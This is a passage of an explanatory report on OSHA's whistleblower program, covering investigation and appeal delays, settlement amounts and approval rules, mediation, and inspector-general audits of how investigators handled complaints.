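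OIG audited this region because a former OSHA investigator had alleged breakdowns there, so its figures are not typical of the country. The auditors found no misconduct and attributed the results partly to caseloads about twice the national average. But OSHA generally assigns complaints by where the worker or most of the witnesses are, so a worker in San Francisco, where several leading AI companies are based, could not simply choose a faster office.

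### Why the limits have little force

OSHA officials told OIG during the 2015 audit that they did not regard the limits as legal requirements and that courts had not penalized the agency for missing them. OSHA had set no goals for finishing investigations within the limits of 30, 60 or 90 days. For fiscal 2016 it adopted a goal of 360 days, four times the longest limit.

Some of the delay came before the investigation began. OSHA's standard practice was for an investigator to contact the worker within five days of the complaint, but in the late cases it took an average of 20 days to assign an investigator. If the employer then took the full 20 days allowed to reply, a 30-day limit had already passed.

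Delay mainly hurts the worker. Someone who has lost her job goes without wages until she finds another or the case ends, and OIG warned in its pandemic audit that evidence and witnesses can also be lost. At an OSHA public meeting in May 2020, some complainants described an investigation that had lasted two and a half years. A long wait may make a dishonest employer harder to expose if its managers forget what they discussed, although it can also hurt an honest employer's defense.

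### Open and overdue cases

The 1,116 overdue investigations that were open in July 2014 made up a quarter of all those in the 2015 audit. Workers in these cases had waited an average of 307 days since filing. More recent budget documents don't give a comparable count, because OSHA now reports how old its open cases are instead of how many are overdue.

According to OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, its annual budget request, open investigations were on average 151 days old in fiscal 2025, down from 184 or 187 days the year before (the document gives both figures). OSHA attributes the drop to special teams that worked through old cases and cut the backlog of the oldest ones by 24 percent, against a target of 3 percent.

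This is an improvement, but 151 days is the average age of open cases, not the time OSHA takes to close one, so it can't be compared directly with the 279 days from 2020. If OSHA opened one case every day and spent exactly 300 days on each, the open cases would range from one day old to nearly 300, and their average age would be about 150 days. Real cases vary in length, and a few very old ones can raise the average age considerably, so the time to close could also be much less than 300 days.

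The average age of open cases also falls when many new cases arrive. In fiscal 2025, the number of complaints OSHA docketed exceeded the number of investigations it completed by 107, which suggests that the number of open cases grew slightly even as the oldest ones closed.

OSHA does not seem to expect the improvement to last. It plans to complete 2,574 investigations in fiscal 2026, down from 3,245 the year before. If it dockets as many complaints as in fiscal 2025, it will end the year with nearly 800 more open cases than it began with. Its target for the average age of open cases is 260 days. Targets are not forecasts, though, and the fiscal 2025 target was 300 days, twice the actual average.

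### How long appeals take

In fiscal 2007, OSHA's appeals committee completed 69 reviews of dismissed section 11(c) complaints in two to nine months, averaging four. By fiscal 2024, pending reviews were 332 days old on average. OSHA reports that in fiscal 2025 it cut that average age to 85 days and the number of pending reviews by 61 percent.

Under most of the other statutes, the next stage is a hearing before an administrative law judge. Judges closed 207 whistleblower cases in fiscal 2007, after an average of 267 days. The average was 243 days for SOX, 247 for nuclear cases, 279 for aviation and 363 for environmental cases. Individual cases took from 10 days to about three years.

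A case that ended in 10 days didn't go through a full hearing, so the average understates the wait for a worker whose case does. Judges told GAO that in complex cases the exchange of evidence and the motions before the hearing can take six months or more. The hearing itself takes a few days to a few weeks. The transcript follows about 30 days later, and each side then has 30 to 60 days to submit its closing arguments. Writing a complex decision may take a month of work, but judges spread it over several months because they have other cases. A case with a full hearing can therefore easily take a year.

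The Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* gives the current figures, but it groups whistleblower cases with other "traditional" labor cases. At the end of fiscal 2025, judges had 725 of these cases pending, with a "pendency" of 14 months. That matches the number of pending cases divided by the 631 that judges closed that year, so it is the time they would need to clear the pending cases at that pace, not an average of completed cases. But judges also received 631 cases in 2025, and if that balance continued, 14 months would be a reasonable estimate of how long an average case lasts.

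The department expects judges to receive 600 such cases a year in fiscal 2026 and 2027 but close only 500, so it projects that pendency will rise to 20 months in 2026 and 22 months in 2027. These projections may be too pessimistic, since the department's projection of 23 months for 2025 was too high.

The last stage inside the department is an appeal to the Administrative Review Board. The dates in the board's database were unreliable, so GAO used documents to establish the length of 109 of the 120 cases the board closed in fiscal 2007. They took from about a month to more than five years, and at least 84 percent exceeded the legal time limits. Board officials considered six to eight months more realistic. The ten aviation cases with known dates took between 469 days (about 15 months) and 2,015 days, while Sarbanes-Oxley cases took between 50 and 945 days.

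The board now appears to be considerably faster. The Department of Labor reports an average of 8.84 months for fiscal 2025, close to what officials had called realistic. However, the board received 94 appeals that year, closed 73, and ended the year with 84 pending. The department expects the average to rise to 12 months in fiscal 2026.

### One aviation case through every stage

Suppose the aircraft mechanic complains to OSHA under AIR21, the case doesn't settle, and the losing side appeals each time. No published figure covers aviation complaints from start to finish, so the table combines the figures available for each stage. It treats a month as 30.4 days.

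| Stage | Older figures | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA investigation (limit 60 days) | 150 days (all statutes, reported 2010) | 279 days (all statutes, early 2020) |
| Period for objecting to OSHA's findings | 30 days | 30 days |
| Administrative law judge | 279 days (aviation average, fiscal 2007) | About 426 days (14-month pendency, fiscal 2025) |
| Administrative Review Board | 469 to 2,015 days (aviation range, fiscal 2007) | About 269 days (average for all cases, fiscal 2025) |
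| Total | 928 to 2,474 days | About 1,004 days |

The older figures add up to between two and a half and nearly seven years, and the latest ones to about two years and nine months. The first stage seems to have become slower and the last one faster. The total excludes the time spent preparing a petition to the board and any appeal to a federal court. It also uses the average time for each stage, but a case that both sides fight to the end probably takes longer than average at every stage.

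Few workers take their cases as far as the board, which closed 73 appeals of all kinds in fiscal 2025, compared with OSHA's 3,245 investigations. OSHA rarely finds in a worker's favor, but if it does so for the mechanic and orders preliminary reinstatement, she will be out of work for about nine months instead of 33.

An accountant who complains under SOX can instead use the kick-out provision to move her claim to federal court after 180 days. In an investigation of average length, that is about 14 weeks before OSHA announces its findings.

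If she moves her claim to court on day 180, she avoids the remaining 824 days in the table, or about 27 months. But she has to start again there with a complaint, an exchange of evidence and possibly a trial. Moving saves time only if the court resolves her claim in less than 27 months.

She also gives up the chance that OSHA will order her employer to reinstate her. Since the kick-out option can remain available after the investigation ends, it may be worth waiting the extra 14 weeks if the investigation is going well.

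## What settlements paid and what they required

Settlements made up 96 percent of the positive outcomes OSHA recorded between fiscal 2018 and 2023, so the program's value to workers depends mostly on what employers agree to pay and what they get in return.

### Payments in fiscal 2007

GAO reviewed 288 signed settlement agreements from fiscal 2007 and found that 258 of them, about 90 percent, gave the worker money. The payments included back pay, compensatory damages and front pay, which covers future wages. Some were for accrued leave, which the employer may have owed a departing worker anyway.

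The table's last column shows the number of agreements with payments divided by the number of complaints OSHA investigated and closed under each statute that year.

| | Agreements with payments | Average | Smallest | Largest | Share of investigated complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11(c) | 172 | $5,288 | $65 | $94,500 | 14% |
| SOX (corporate fraud) | 35 | $133,575 | $5,000 | $775,000 | 14% |
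| Trucking | 38 | $6,617 | $176 | $81,500 | 14% |
| AIR21 (aviation) | 6 | $10,083 | $1,000 | $22,500 | 13% |
| Environmental statutes | 5 | $41,821 | $2,000 | $99,920 | 8% |
| ERA (nuclear) | 2 | $70,176 | $8,000 | $132,352 | 8% |
| All | 258 | $23,604 | $65 | $775,000 | 14% |

Several of these averages rest on very few cases. The two nuclear workers received $8,000 and $132,352, so the average of $70,176 is far from what either received. The aviation average comes from six agreements and the environmental average from five. The SOX average is more reliable, but it would fall to about $115,000 without the largest payment. The overall average is not very useful either, because SOX settlements account for about three-quarters of the money. The average under all the other statutes combined was about $7,000.

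About one in seven complainants got a documented payment under SOX and about one in seven did under section 11(c), or slightly more if we allow for settlements without a signed agreement on file. The amount was 25 times as high under SOX.

Much of that gap probably reflects differences in salary. For a hypothetical warehouse worker earning $600 a week, $5,288 is about nine weeks' pay. For a hypothetical finance manager earning $150,000 a year, $133,575 is about 46 weeks' pay. The SOX settlement is about 25 times as large in dollars, but only about five times as large relative to these salaries. GAO's figures don't include the workers' wages or how long they were unemployed, so we can't tell what share of their losses they recovered. The figures are also in 2007 dollars, and prices have risen by more than half since then.

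### Recent orders

OSHA's annual outcome tables give the number of settlements but not the amounts, and the whistleblower chapter of its fiscal 2027 budget request gives no total for money recovered. The orders OSHA issues after merit findings are not settlements, but they give some sense of recent amounts.

In August 2025, the Department of Labor (2025) announced that OSHA had ordered Union Pacific to reinstate a railroad engineer and pay more than $300,000, including punitive damages and attorney's fees. The company had fired the engineer for reporting a work injury and seeking medical care. In January 2026, Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Orders Reinstatement After Retaliation Over Safety Concerns* (2026) described an order awarding a Texas truck driver more than $100,000.

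The payment was smaller in the Oklahoma pipeline case from April 2026, where OSHA ordered the employer to pay more than $35,000 and reinstate an inspector it had fired. *Pipeline Inspector Reinstated After Retaliation Filing* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) reports that the inspector had stopped work on the pipeline and contacted an independent testing company to check the risks. The employer fired the inspector, citing a failure to follow the chain of command, but later confirmed that the concerns were valid.

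SOX orders can be much larger. Brasseur (2022), a journalist at Compliance Week, reported that OSHA had ordered ExxonMobil to reinstate two employees and pay them more than $800,000. OSHA's *50 Years of Protecting Workers from Retaliation* lists a September 2022 order for Wells Fargo to pay more than $22 million over its treatment of an executive, an amount far outside the usual range.

These cases are a poor guide to what a typical complainant gets, since merit findings are rare and exclude everyone who settled. Payment may also be delayed, because if the employer objects and asks for a hearing, the order to pay is suspended until the case ends. Only preliminary reinstatement takes effect in the meantime.

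### What OSHA checks before approving a settlement

The parties must submit any settlement they reach during the investigation to OSHA, with a few exceptions under environmental laws. According to OSHA's *Settling a Whistleblower Case*, the agency approves an agreement only if both sides enter into it knowingly and voluntarily, it gives the worker appropriate relief, and it does not undermine the whistleblower law.

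The standards for "appropriate relief" in OSHA's 2022 manual set no minimum payment or share of lost wages. They allow a worker to accept less than full restitution to end the case sooner, and they treat concessions by both sides as inevitable.

OSHA prefers that the parties use its standard agreement. In the sample from OSHA (2016), the employer promises not to retaliate against the complainant or any other employee. Optional clauses commit the employer to posting a notice about whistleblower rights or training its managers. According to the manual, such measures are particularly important when the worker isn't coming back, since coworkers may otherwise conclude that people lose their jobs for reporting problems. Another optional clause states that the employer neither admits nor denies breaking the law.

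The agreement should also remove any mention of the complaint and the punishment from the worker's personnel file, and guarantee at least a neutral reference. These terms may be worth more than a few thousand dollars to someone looking for work in a small industry.

Under most of the statutes, an approved settlement becomes a final order of the Secretary of Labor, which a federal court can enforce. If an employer breaks a section 11(c) settlement, the government may sue, or the worker can bring her own claim for breach of contract.

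If the parties settle privately and refuse to show OSHA the agreement, the agency may dismiss the complaint. OSHA's count of dismissals may therefore include some cases in which the worker was paid.

### Terms that restrict later reporting

An employer that pays to end a dispute may also want the worker to stop reporting it to regulators. OSHA does not allow this. Garrahan (2016), in *New policy guidelines for approving settlement agreements in whistleblower cases*, a memo to OSHA's regional offices, set out criteria for rejecting what the agency calls "gag" provisions, and the 2022 manual keeps them almost unchanged. OSHA will not approve an agreement that requires a worker to:

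- withhold information from the government, or stay out of its investigations and proceedings;
- tell the employer before she contacts the government;
- declare that she has not already reported anything, or that she knows of no violations;
- give up an award from a government program that pays for tips, such as the one run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), or hand the award over to the employer.

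The third rule protects people who have reported in confidence. Without it, a worker who had already contacted the SEC might have to reveal that she had done so, sign a false statement or turn down the settlement.

Many agreements contain broad confidentiality or non-disparagement clauses that apply "except as provided by law". Garrahan warned that employees may not understand what rights this leaves them. OSHA therefore asks the parties to remove the clause or add a prominent statement that the employee may still give the government information without notifying the employer.

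That statement does not mention journalists or the public, so a settlement may let a worker call a regulator but not a newspaper. The two sides can also agree to keep the settlement itself confidential, but OSHA will not be a party to that agreement. It keeps an unredacted copy that the public can request under the Freedom of Information Act, although exemptions may apply.

The agency also reviews penalties for breaking the agreement. It may refuse a clause that would make the worker pay far more than the breach would cost the employer, and it can consider whether the worker could afford the penalty.

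If the worker promises not to take certain jobs, the investigator must ask whether she feels this limits her ability to work in her field and, if so, whether the payment makes up for it. The stronger her case, the less acceptable the promise is, unless the employer pays very well for it.

These checks matter most in SOX, railroad and nuclear cases, where the parties usually write their own agreements. But the outcome tables don't record how often OSHA demands changes or refuses approval, so it is hard to tell how strictly the agency applies its policy.

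### Getting the job back

When OSHA finds that an employer fired someone illegally, reinstatement is the default remedy. OSHA's manual reserves front pay for rare cases, such as when the job no longer exists or hostility would make returning unbearable. Front pay seems more common in settlements. GAO noted that it often replaced reinstatement in the agreements it read, but GAO's figures cover only payments and don't show how many workers returned to their jobs.

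OSHA's standard agreement contains some of the missing information. One option applies when the employer offers the job back, and it records whether the worker accepts. The other applies when the employer is not offering reinstatement "and/or" the worker is not seeking it. Counting these clauses would show how many workers agreed to return, but not always whether the others wanted to, because the second option covers both workers whose employers refused to take them back and workers who never wanted to return.

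Reinstatement orders don't show how many workers returned to their jobs, either. An order requires the employer to make a genuine job offer, but the worker may decline it, in which case her back pay stops accumulating. Even if every merit finding from fiscal 2018 to 2023 had put someone back to work, that would be about 34 people a year. Any additional returns would have to come from settlements.

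### Mediation

Some settlements come from OSHA's Alternative Dispute Resolution program, which began in October 2012 as a one-year pilot in the Chicago and San Francisco regions. OSHA's *Whistleblower Alternative Dispute Resolution (ADR) Program* (2012) authorized each region to hold up to 15 sessions with a mediator and an unlimited number of "early resolution" negotiations, in which an OSHA employee experienced in whistleblower cases helps the two sides reach an agreement. From 2015, OSHA let the administrator of every region decide whether to offer early resolution.

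OSHA's *Alternative Dispute Resolution (ADR) Processes for Whistleblower Protection Programs* (2019) describes the current procedure. When OSHA dockets a complaint in a participating region, it sends both sides a form offering the program. If both accept, OSHA pauses the investigation and assigns a facilitator who has no part in deciding the case. The facilitator passes documents and proposals between the two sides and may draft an agreement, which needs the same approval as any other settlement. Either side can leave at any time, and the case then goes to an investigator. The facilitator can't tell the investigator what anyone offered or admitted, although the parties may share their own statements.

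The facilitator may discuss the strengths and weaknesses of each side's position, but may not judge whether the complaint has merit or tell the worker how much to ask for. This keeps the facilitator neutral, but it disadvantages a worker without a lawyer, who is less likely than the employer to know what her claim is worth. A failed negotiation also adds to the worker's wait, because the investigation pauses during the talks.

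OSHA concluded from the pilot that early resolution was effective and that the parties wanted it. The 2019 directive gives no settlement rate or average payment to support this, although it requires regions to track the program's activity. The form used to close each negotiation records the dates and whether the parties agreed, but not the settlement amount. In its fiscal 2027 budget request, OSHA said it would centralize the team during fiscal 2026 to give all eligible cases access to the program.

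### Quick relief or a discount

Settlements may be common because they give workers money while they need it and spare both sides a long dispute. A worker who has already found another job may not want to spend years on a case, even a strong one. Or workers may be accepting too little because a ruling is slow and uncertain.

Suppose the aircraft mechanic has a 40 percent chance of winning $60,000. Her claim is then worth $24,000 on average. But she has rent to pay, and a dollar at the end of the case is worth only 75 cents to her today, so she will accept anything above $18,000. The airline faces the same average loss of $24,000 and expects to spend another $30,000 on lawyers, so it saves money on any settlement below $54,000. The two sides could therefore agree on any amount between $18,000 and $54,000.

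Even the top of that range is less than the mechanic would get if she won, but that alone doesn't show that the program failed her. She might lose, and a worker with a weak claim should expect a smaller settlement. Delay lowers her minimum from $24,000 to $18,000, and a quick decision would largely prevent that drop. Delay can also raise the settlement, because back pay keeps accumulating and the employer would owe more if it lost. If her chance of winning is only 40 percent because investigators tend to miss evidence, the program is responsible for more of the shortfall.

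The existing evidence fits both readings. Workers nearly always have to consent to a settlement, but people accept bad deals when the alternative is worse. In fiscal 2007, section 11(c) payments were small, and the government did not go to court over any of the complaints referred to its lawyers. The small payments could reflect workers' weak bargaining position, or simply low wages and short periods out of work.

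To tell the two readings apart, researchers would need to know what each worker had lost, when she settled, whether she had a lawyer and how strong her evidence was. They could then compare similar complaints in fast and slow regions. If workers with strong evidence recovered a smaller share of their losses in the slow regions, that would suggest they accepted less because of the delay. If the shares were about the same, the benign reading would be more plausible.

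OSHA has part of this information, since it keeps a copy of each settlement agreement it approves. It would be harder to establish how strong the evidence was in each case, because the agency doesn't require a report of investigation when a case settles. To make this possible, investigators would have to record their view of the evidence before the parties signed.

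## What auditors found in the investigation files

How well OSHA investigates affects both what a worker can get in a settlement and her chance of winning without one. The best evidence on this comes from auditors, most of them from OIG, the Labor Department's internal auditor, who checked case files to see whether investigators had taken the required steps. The share of files with a missing step ranged from 18 to 96 percent, but the auditors tested different kinds of cases against different lists of steps.

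### Audits before 2010

GAO's *Whistleblowers* (1988) covered only trucking complaints. GAO found that OSHA gave the program too little management attention and publicity, and sometimes missed the 60-day limit. OSHA also had no procedure for telling the Department of Transportation about the safety violations that truckers reported.

The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Nationwide Audit of OSHA's Section 11(c) Discrimination Investigations* (1997) drew on 653 cases from fiscal 1995. Many files did not record how much pay the worker had lost, so the auditors could not check whether the settlements were meant to recover it. The auditors thought OSHA might be settling cases too early because of the 90-day limit, and recommended that OSHA and the department's lawyers agree on which cases needed legal advice. OSHA accepted that early settlements might serve workers poorly, but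 it called the recommendation appropriate only in theory and pointed to the department's plans for mediation.

The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of OSHA's ERA and EPA Whistleblower Investigations* (2001) was mainly about missed deadlines in nuclear and environmental cases. Its interviews with 41 investigators also give some idea of why these cases were hard to investigate well. The complainants were usually well educated, often engineers, and the issues were highly technical. An investigator with no formal training in the law or the nuclear industry might face lawyers who knew both. OIG recommended training in the legal and technical issues. OSHA agreed and said it was developing a specialized course.

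### The eight essential elements

*Complainants Did Not Always Receive Appropriate Investigations Under the Whistleblower Protection Program* (2010), a report by the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General, estimated how often investigators skipped required steps. The auditors picked eight steps from OSHA's manual that they considered essential, and an official from OSHA's whistleblower office agreed with their choice.

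The auditors then drew a random sample of 159 dismissed, withdrawn and settled investigations from four regions, based in Philadelphia, Atlanta, Chicago and Denver. All were section 11(c), SOX or trucking cases that OSHA had decided in the year ending October 2009. Cases under these three statutes made up 87 percent of the agency's caseload.

The auditors did not count a step as missing if it did not apply to the case. For example, they did not expect witness interviews when a worker dropped a case almost immediately. The last column of the table gives OIG's national estimates. OIG weighted the sampled files to produce them, so they differ from the ratio of the other two columns.

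| Essential element | Files to which it applied | Files with no evidence of it | Estimated national rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Formal interview with the worker | 135 | 33 | 23% |
| 2. Signed statement or recording of that interview | 99 | 19 | 22% |
| 3. Asking the worker to suggest witnesses | 127 | 48 | 44% |
| 4. Interviewing, or trying to interview, all of the worker's relevant witnesses | 51 | 21 | 37% |
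| 5. Signed statements or recordings from those witnesses | 38 | 12 | 38% |
| 6. Some face-to-face interviews or on-site work | 129 | 66 | 46% |
| 7. Adequate opportunity for the worker to answer the employer's defense | 104 | 40 | 38% |
| 8. Closing conference with the worker | 99 | 14 | 15% |
| At least one element missing | 148 | 116 | 80% |

OIG was 90 percent confident that the true overall rate lay between 72 and 87 percent. The rates for individual elements are less certain because some steps applied to few files. For the fourth element, the range is 24 to 50 percent.

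The seventh element matters more than the closing conference. A worker who never had a closing conference may have lost only a last chance to add evidence. But if an airline claims that it fired a mechanic for missing three shifts, and the investigator never asks her about them, she can't point out that she had swapped those shifts with a coworker with her supervisor's approval. The investigator may then accept an explanation that a phone call would have disproved.

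Investigators missed the sixth element most often, and that omission is also the easiest to excuse. OSHA officials said that backlogs and travel distances made visits impractical in some cases, and the manual called for them only "when practical". Investigators did everything by phone or email in 19 percent of cases in the Chicago region and 68 percent in the Philadelphia region. But excluding this element would have lowered the overall rate only to 74 percent.

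The audit measured what the files contained, so an investigator who interviewed a witness but kept no record would have been counted as skipping the interview. The third element was also fairly strict, since a form letter asking for names was not enough. Still, a supervisor or government lawyer who relies on the file can't use an unrecorded interview.

OSHA's manual also required a supervisor to check each completed file. The auditors found no evidence of this check in half the cases. None of the 39 supervisors in the four regions had completed both courses that OSHA required of its investigators. Three of the six supervisors the auditors interviewed said they had little or no experience investigating whistleblower cases.

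Some regions had also developed practices that put workers at a disadvantage. When an investigator couldn't reach a worker, one region recorded the complaint as withdrawn rather than dismissed, as it should have been, which took away the worker's right to appeal. This practice also means that some withdrawals in OSHA's statistics were not the worker's choice. Two regions gave hard-to-reach workers five days to respond before closing the case, instead of the ten the manual required.

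OSHA accepted all of OIG's recommendations and said it was already reviewing the program from top to bottom. An agency spokesperson later told Safety+Health, for its article *'We haven't done a good job'*, that OSHA had adopted a uniform policy of sharing employers' responses with complainants, which addresses part of the seventh element.

### Three complaints from one helicopter worker

The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Whistleblower Protection Program Complaint* (2011) shows what a poor investigation looks like in practice by following one man's complaints step by step. Terry Wallum worked for Bell Helicopter Textron and complained to OSHA three times under AIR21, the aviation statute. OIG reviewed the cases at the request of Edolphus Towns, then chair of the House oversight committee.

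In September 2005, Wallum alleged that company and government personnel had threatened him for reporting improper work procedures. The investigator interviewed a supervisor and two government inspectors, but not the managers Wallum had named. According to the investigation report, interviewing them did not seem necessary because the company had provided a lengthy position paper. Under OSHA's manual, however, an employer's assertions were not evidence, and the investigator generally needed to test them. OSHA dismissed the complaint, concluding that Wallum had suffered no adverse action.

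Wallum complained again in March 2008, after the company suspended him. This time the file contained no evidence that the investigator had interviewed anyone at the company. OSHA found that Wallum's reporting had not contributed to the suspension. In both investigations, OSHA sent him the company's position papers and asked him to reply in writing, but the auditors found no sign that the investigator ever discussed the replies with him.

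In May 2009 he complained that the company had fired him. OSHA dismissed the complaint without investigating, so that he could combine it with his earlier case, which was already on appeal. The agency had no authority to do this, and the Administrative Review Board refused to combine the cases. The regional office acknowledged each failure OIG described. Managers told the auditors they now returned files to investigators who had not followed up every lead.

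OSHA also never documented a sound reason for asserting that AIR21 covered Bell Helicopter Textron. The statute covers airlines and their contractors, and the company argued from the start that it was neither. When Wallum appealed the second and third dismissals, an administrative law judge threw out both cases because the company was not a covered employer. If the judge was right, even a flawless investigation would not have helped Wallum under AIR21, though he might have learned years earlier that the statute did not apply. His appeal of the ruling on the second complaint was still pending when OIG published its report.

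OIG recommended that supervisors check every complaint for coverage before an investigation begins, and OSHA said it would require this. The 2011 report also gives the overall rate from the previous year's audit as 77 percent instead of 80, without explaining the change. This could be a mistake, because 77 percent was the audit's figure for the share of complaints that workers withdrew or OSHA dismissed.

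### The 2015 follow-up

Five years later, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (OIG) sampled 132 closed complaints that OSHA had received in its New York, Atlanta and Dallas regions between October 2012 and March 2014. It found a missing step in 24 of them, or 18 percent, and described this as an improvement on the 80 percent it had found earlier.

The program probably did improve, but the two rates are not comparable, partly because the sample included complaints that OSHA had closed at intake. These complaints need far fewer steps, and they made up 58 percent of those from which OIG drew its sample. OSHA had to contact the employer in only 60 of the 132 cases, and witnesses in only 33. If all 24 flawed cases were among those 60, the rate for that group would be 40 percent.

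The list of steps was also different and, for the most part, easier to satisfy. It had seven elements:

1. contact with the worker;
2. contact with the employer;
3. identifying and contacting witnesses;
4. addressing each element of retaliation;
5. supervisory review;
6. notifying the worker of the decision;
7. notifying the worker of her appeal rights.

The 2015 test no longer separately required a formal interview, face-to-face work, a chance to answer the employer's defense or a closing conference, so an investigation could pass it but fail the 2010 test.

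Two measures are similar enough to compare. The 2010 audit found that investigators had failed to pursue all of the worker's relevant witnesses in 21 of the 51 files where this applied. The 2015 audit found four of 33 files in which they had not tried to interview witnesses the worker had identified. The share of files without evidence of supervisory review fell from 50 to 9 percent, although simple intake closures probably account for some of that drop. These figures suggest progress, but the samples were small and came from different regions.

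OSHA agreed with OIG's recommendations but disputed the 18 percent figure. It objected mainly to how OIG treated complaints that workers had refused to let OSHA close at intake. OSHA opened and dismissed such complaints in a single letter, although its guidance called for two separate steps, and OIG counted four of them as errors. Without those four, at least 20 of the 132 complaints, or 15 percent, would still have had a missing step.

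Some lapses clearly affected the worker. In one case, the investigator contacted the employer before the worker agreed to go ahead, and the worker then withdrew. In another, OSHA dismissed a complaint as late even though the worker had filed it on time with another department, which should have extended the deadline.

The audit also checked whether OSHA had told other agencies about the violations workers reported. OIG compared OSHA's records with those of the Department of Transportation and the SEC, and found that 23 percent of the alleged violations had not reached the agency responsible. OSHA took an average of 197 days to report violations to the Department of Transportation. One complaint from May 2010 did not arrive until January 2013. In some cases OSHA had a reason for not passing the allegation on, such as the worker's worry about the other agency getting involved.

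OSHA's own safety inspectors did not always hear about hazards either. In 10 of 31 workplace safety cases, the file contained no evidence that the investigator had told them. OSHA disagreed with OIG's testing method but, according to the auditors, gave no evidence to support its position. GAO had raised the same concern about trucking complaints 27 years earlier.

### The allegations about the San Francisco office

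The worst results come from Region IX, which covers California, Nevada, Arizona, Hawaii and several Pacific territories. OIG did not name the former investigator whose allegations led to the audit, but the dates and office match those of Darrell Whitman, a lawyer who had taken his complaints to the press.

Whitman joined the San Francisco office in 2010. According to BrokeAndBroker's *DOL Whistleblower Darrell Whitman Files Emergency Request* (2017), he and some of his colleagues began complaining in 2011 that managers were preventing them from protecting whistleblowers. In early 2015 he told a local television station that OSHA was hostile to whistleblowers, the trade magazine ISHN reported in *OSHA investigator blows whistle on agency's mismanagement of whistleblower protections*. OSHA fired him that May.

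Insurance Journal's *Fired OSHA Whistleblower Claims Investigator Turns Whistleblower* (2017) reports Whitman's allegation that his superiors told him to drop more than a dozen cases, including ones about poor aircraft maintenance and nuclear plant workers who smoked marijuana. He also claimed that the Labor Department dismissed complaints in deference to influential companies, and that this practice came from its upper levels. If true, this would be far more serious than missed interviews, because some dismissals would have been deliberate.

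Whitman took his claims to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles disclosures by federal employees. On July 6, 2018, that office referred an investigator's allegations about Region IX to Alexander Acosta, then Secretary of Labor. It had found a substantial likelihood that the allegations revealed violations of law and gross mismanagement, which was a reason to investigate but did not establish that they were true. Acosta asked OIG to look into them, and a memo by Lewis (2018), *Audit of Whistleblower Protection Programs in Region IX*, announced the audit that August.

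The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General published its findings on November 23, 2020. It had tested a sample of complaints from October 2010 to September 2018, interviewed staff, and reviewed 15 cases and 77 allegations the former investigator had supplied. It found that 96 percent of the sampled investigations lacked at least one essential element. Whistleblowers Blog puts the count at 72 out of 75 and reports that the most common failures were in supervisory review and contact with the complainant.

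OIG called these results worse than those of its 2010 and 2015 audits. They are certainly bad, but OIG had changed the list again.

| Audit | Cases | Sample | Steps tested | At least one step missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Section 11(c), SOX and trucking investigations in four regions, decided in the year to October 2009 | 148 | Eight, not counting supervisory review | 80% |
| 2015 | Complaints under all statutes in three regions, including those closed at intake, received October 2012 to March 2014 | 132 | Seven, including supervisory review | 18% |
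| 2020 | Investigations in Region IX, from complaints dated October 2010 to September 2018 | 75 | Eight, including supervisory review | 96% |

Supervisory review was among the steps Region IX missed most often, but it was not one of the eight elements in the 2010 audit. Auditors tested it separately that year and found it missing in half of the files. If it was missing equally often in the files with no other gap, including it would have raised the share of files with at least one gap in 2010 from 80 to about 90 percent. Region IX would then look only slightly worse than the four regions did in 2010, but still much worse than the regions in the 2015 audit, even if every flawed case in that audit had passed intake.

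OIG did not confirm the former investigator's allegations of misconduct. It found that the evidence did not support three of his five general allegations, and it could not substantiate the other two because he provided no evidence for them and declined an interview. He had also made 72 specific allegations about the 15 cases. OSHA's records and OIG's interviews did not support 47 of these, OIG lacked the information or records to decide another 24, and one had some merit.

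These results count against the claim that managers deliberately buried complaints, but they do not rule it out. OIG could not resolve a third of the specific allegations, and it judged many of the others partly from the office's own files, nearly all of which were deficient in the sample it reviewed. A verbal instruction to drop a case might not appear in the file. An investigator who dropped a case under pressure could leave much the same incomplete file as one who had no time for it. The former investigator could have helped fill the gaps, but he chose not to speak to the auditors.

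OIG also had to decide whether the incomplete investigations amounted to gross mismanagement, even if nobody had acted in bad faith. After reviewing the cases for two years, it concluded that it did not have enough information to tell whether the missing elements had a significant adverse effect on OSHA's mission. OSHA agreed with OIG's recommendations, which included tracking whether investigators complete each essential element, and said that strengthening the program remained one of its top priorities.

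Region IX had faced similar accusations decades earlier. GAO's *OSHA Personnel Practices* describes allegations that OSHA had improperly handled 46 retaliation complaints there. GAO recommended that the Secretary of Labor ask the inspector general to investigate.

### Does a missing step mean a wrong result?

Advocates have used the audits to explain why so few whistleblowers win. *Inspector General Rips OSHA Whistleblower Program* (2010), a press release from Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility published by Common Dreams, said that most investigations missed basic steps and that fired whistleblowers rarely won "as a result".

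None of the audits decided the cases again, so they do not establish whether OSHA decided them correctly. The 2010 audit explicitly excluded the question of whether OSHA's determinations were appropriate, and the report on Wallum's complaints warned readers not to treat it as a comment on their merits. The 2015 audit tested whether reviews were complete, and in 2020 OIG said it could not measure the effect of the missing steps.

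A dismissal can be correct even if the investigation was poor. Some workers filed too late, worked for an employer the statute doesn't cover, or lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to their reports. Interviewing more witnesses would not change the outcome of such a case. The audits can't be used to estimate how common these cases are.

A rough calculation shows how much the missing steps could have affected outcomes. In the year that the 2010 audit covered, OSHA closed 1,602 investigations under the three statutes. Of these, 366, or 23 percent, ended in a settlement or merit finding, and the other 1,236 ended in dismissal or withdrawal. If 80 percent of those 1,236 had a missing step, that is about 990 cases. If a proper investigation would have changed the result in one of every 20 of them, the share ending in a settlement or merit finding would have risen to 26 percent. At one in every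 four, it would have risen to 38 percent. The audit is consistent with either figure, so the failing could have been modest or very serious.

There is reason to think the errors hurt workers more often than employers. All eight elements on the 2010 list concern the worker's side of the case: her account, her witnesses and her response to the employer. The employer holds most of the documents and can have a lawyer write its defense. When an investigator does too little, that defense is often the most complete account in the file.

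The eight elements may understate the problem, because none directly tests whether the investigator checked the employer's explanation. A file could pass if the investigator interviewed the worker and all her witnesses and held a closing conference, but never asked for the attendance records of coworkers the employer did not fire. OIG did look for this kind of checking in Wallum's case and found almost none.

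But a weak investigation can also lead OSHA to accept a claim it should have rejected. The 1997 audit found that the Labor Department's lawyers had returned many section 11(c) cases to OSHA because they thought the cases lacked merit. Perhaps the investigators had been too generous to the workers, or perhaps the claims were sound and the workers were harmed because the investigators had not gathered enough evidence to go to court.

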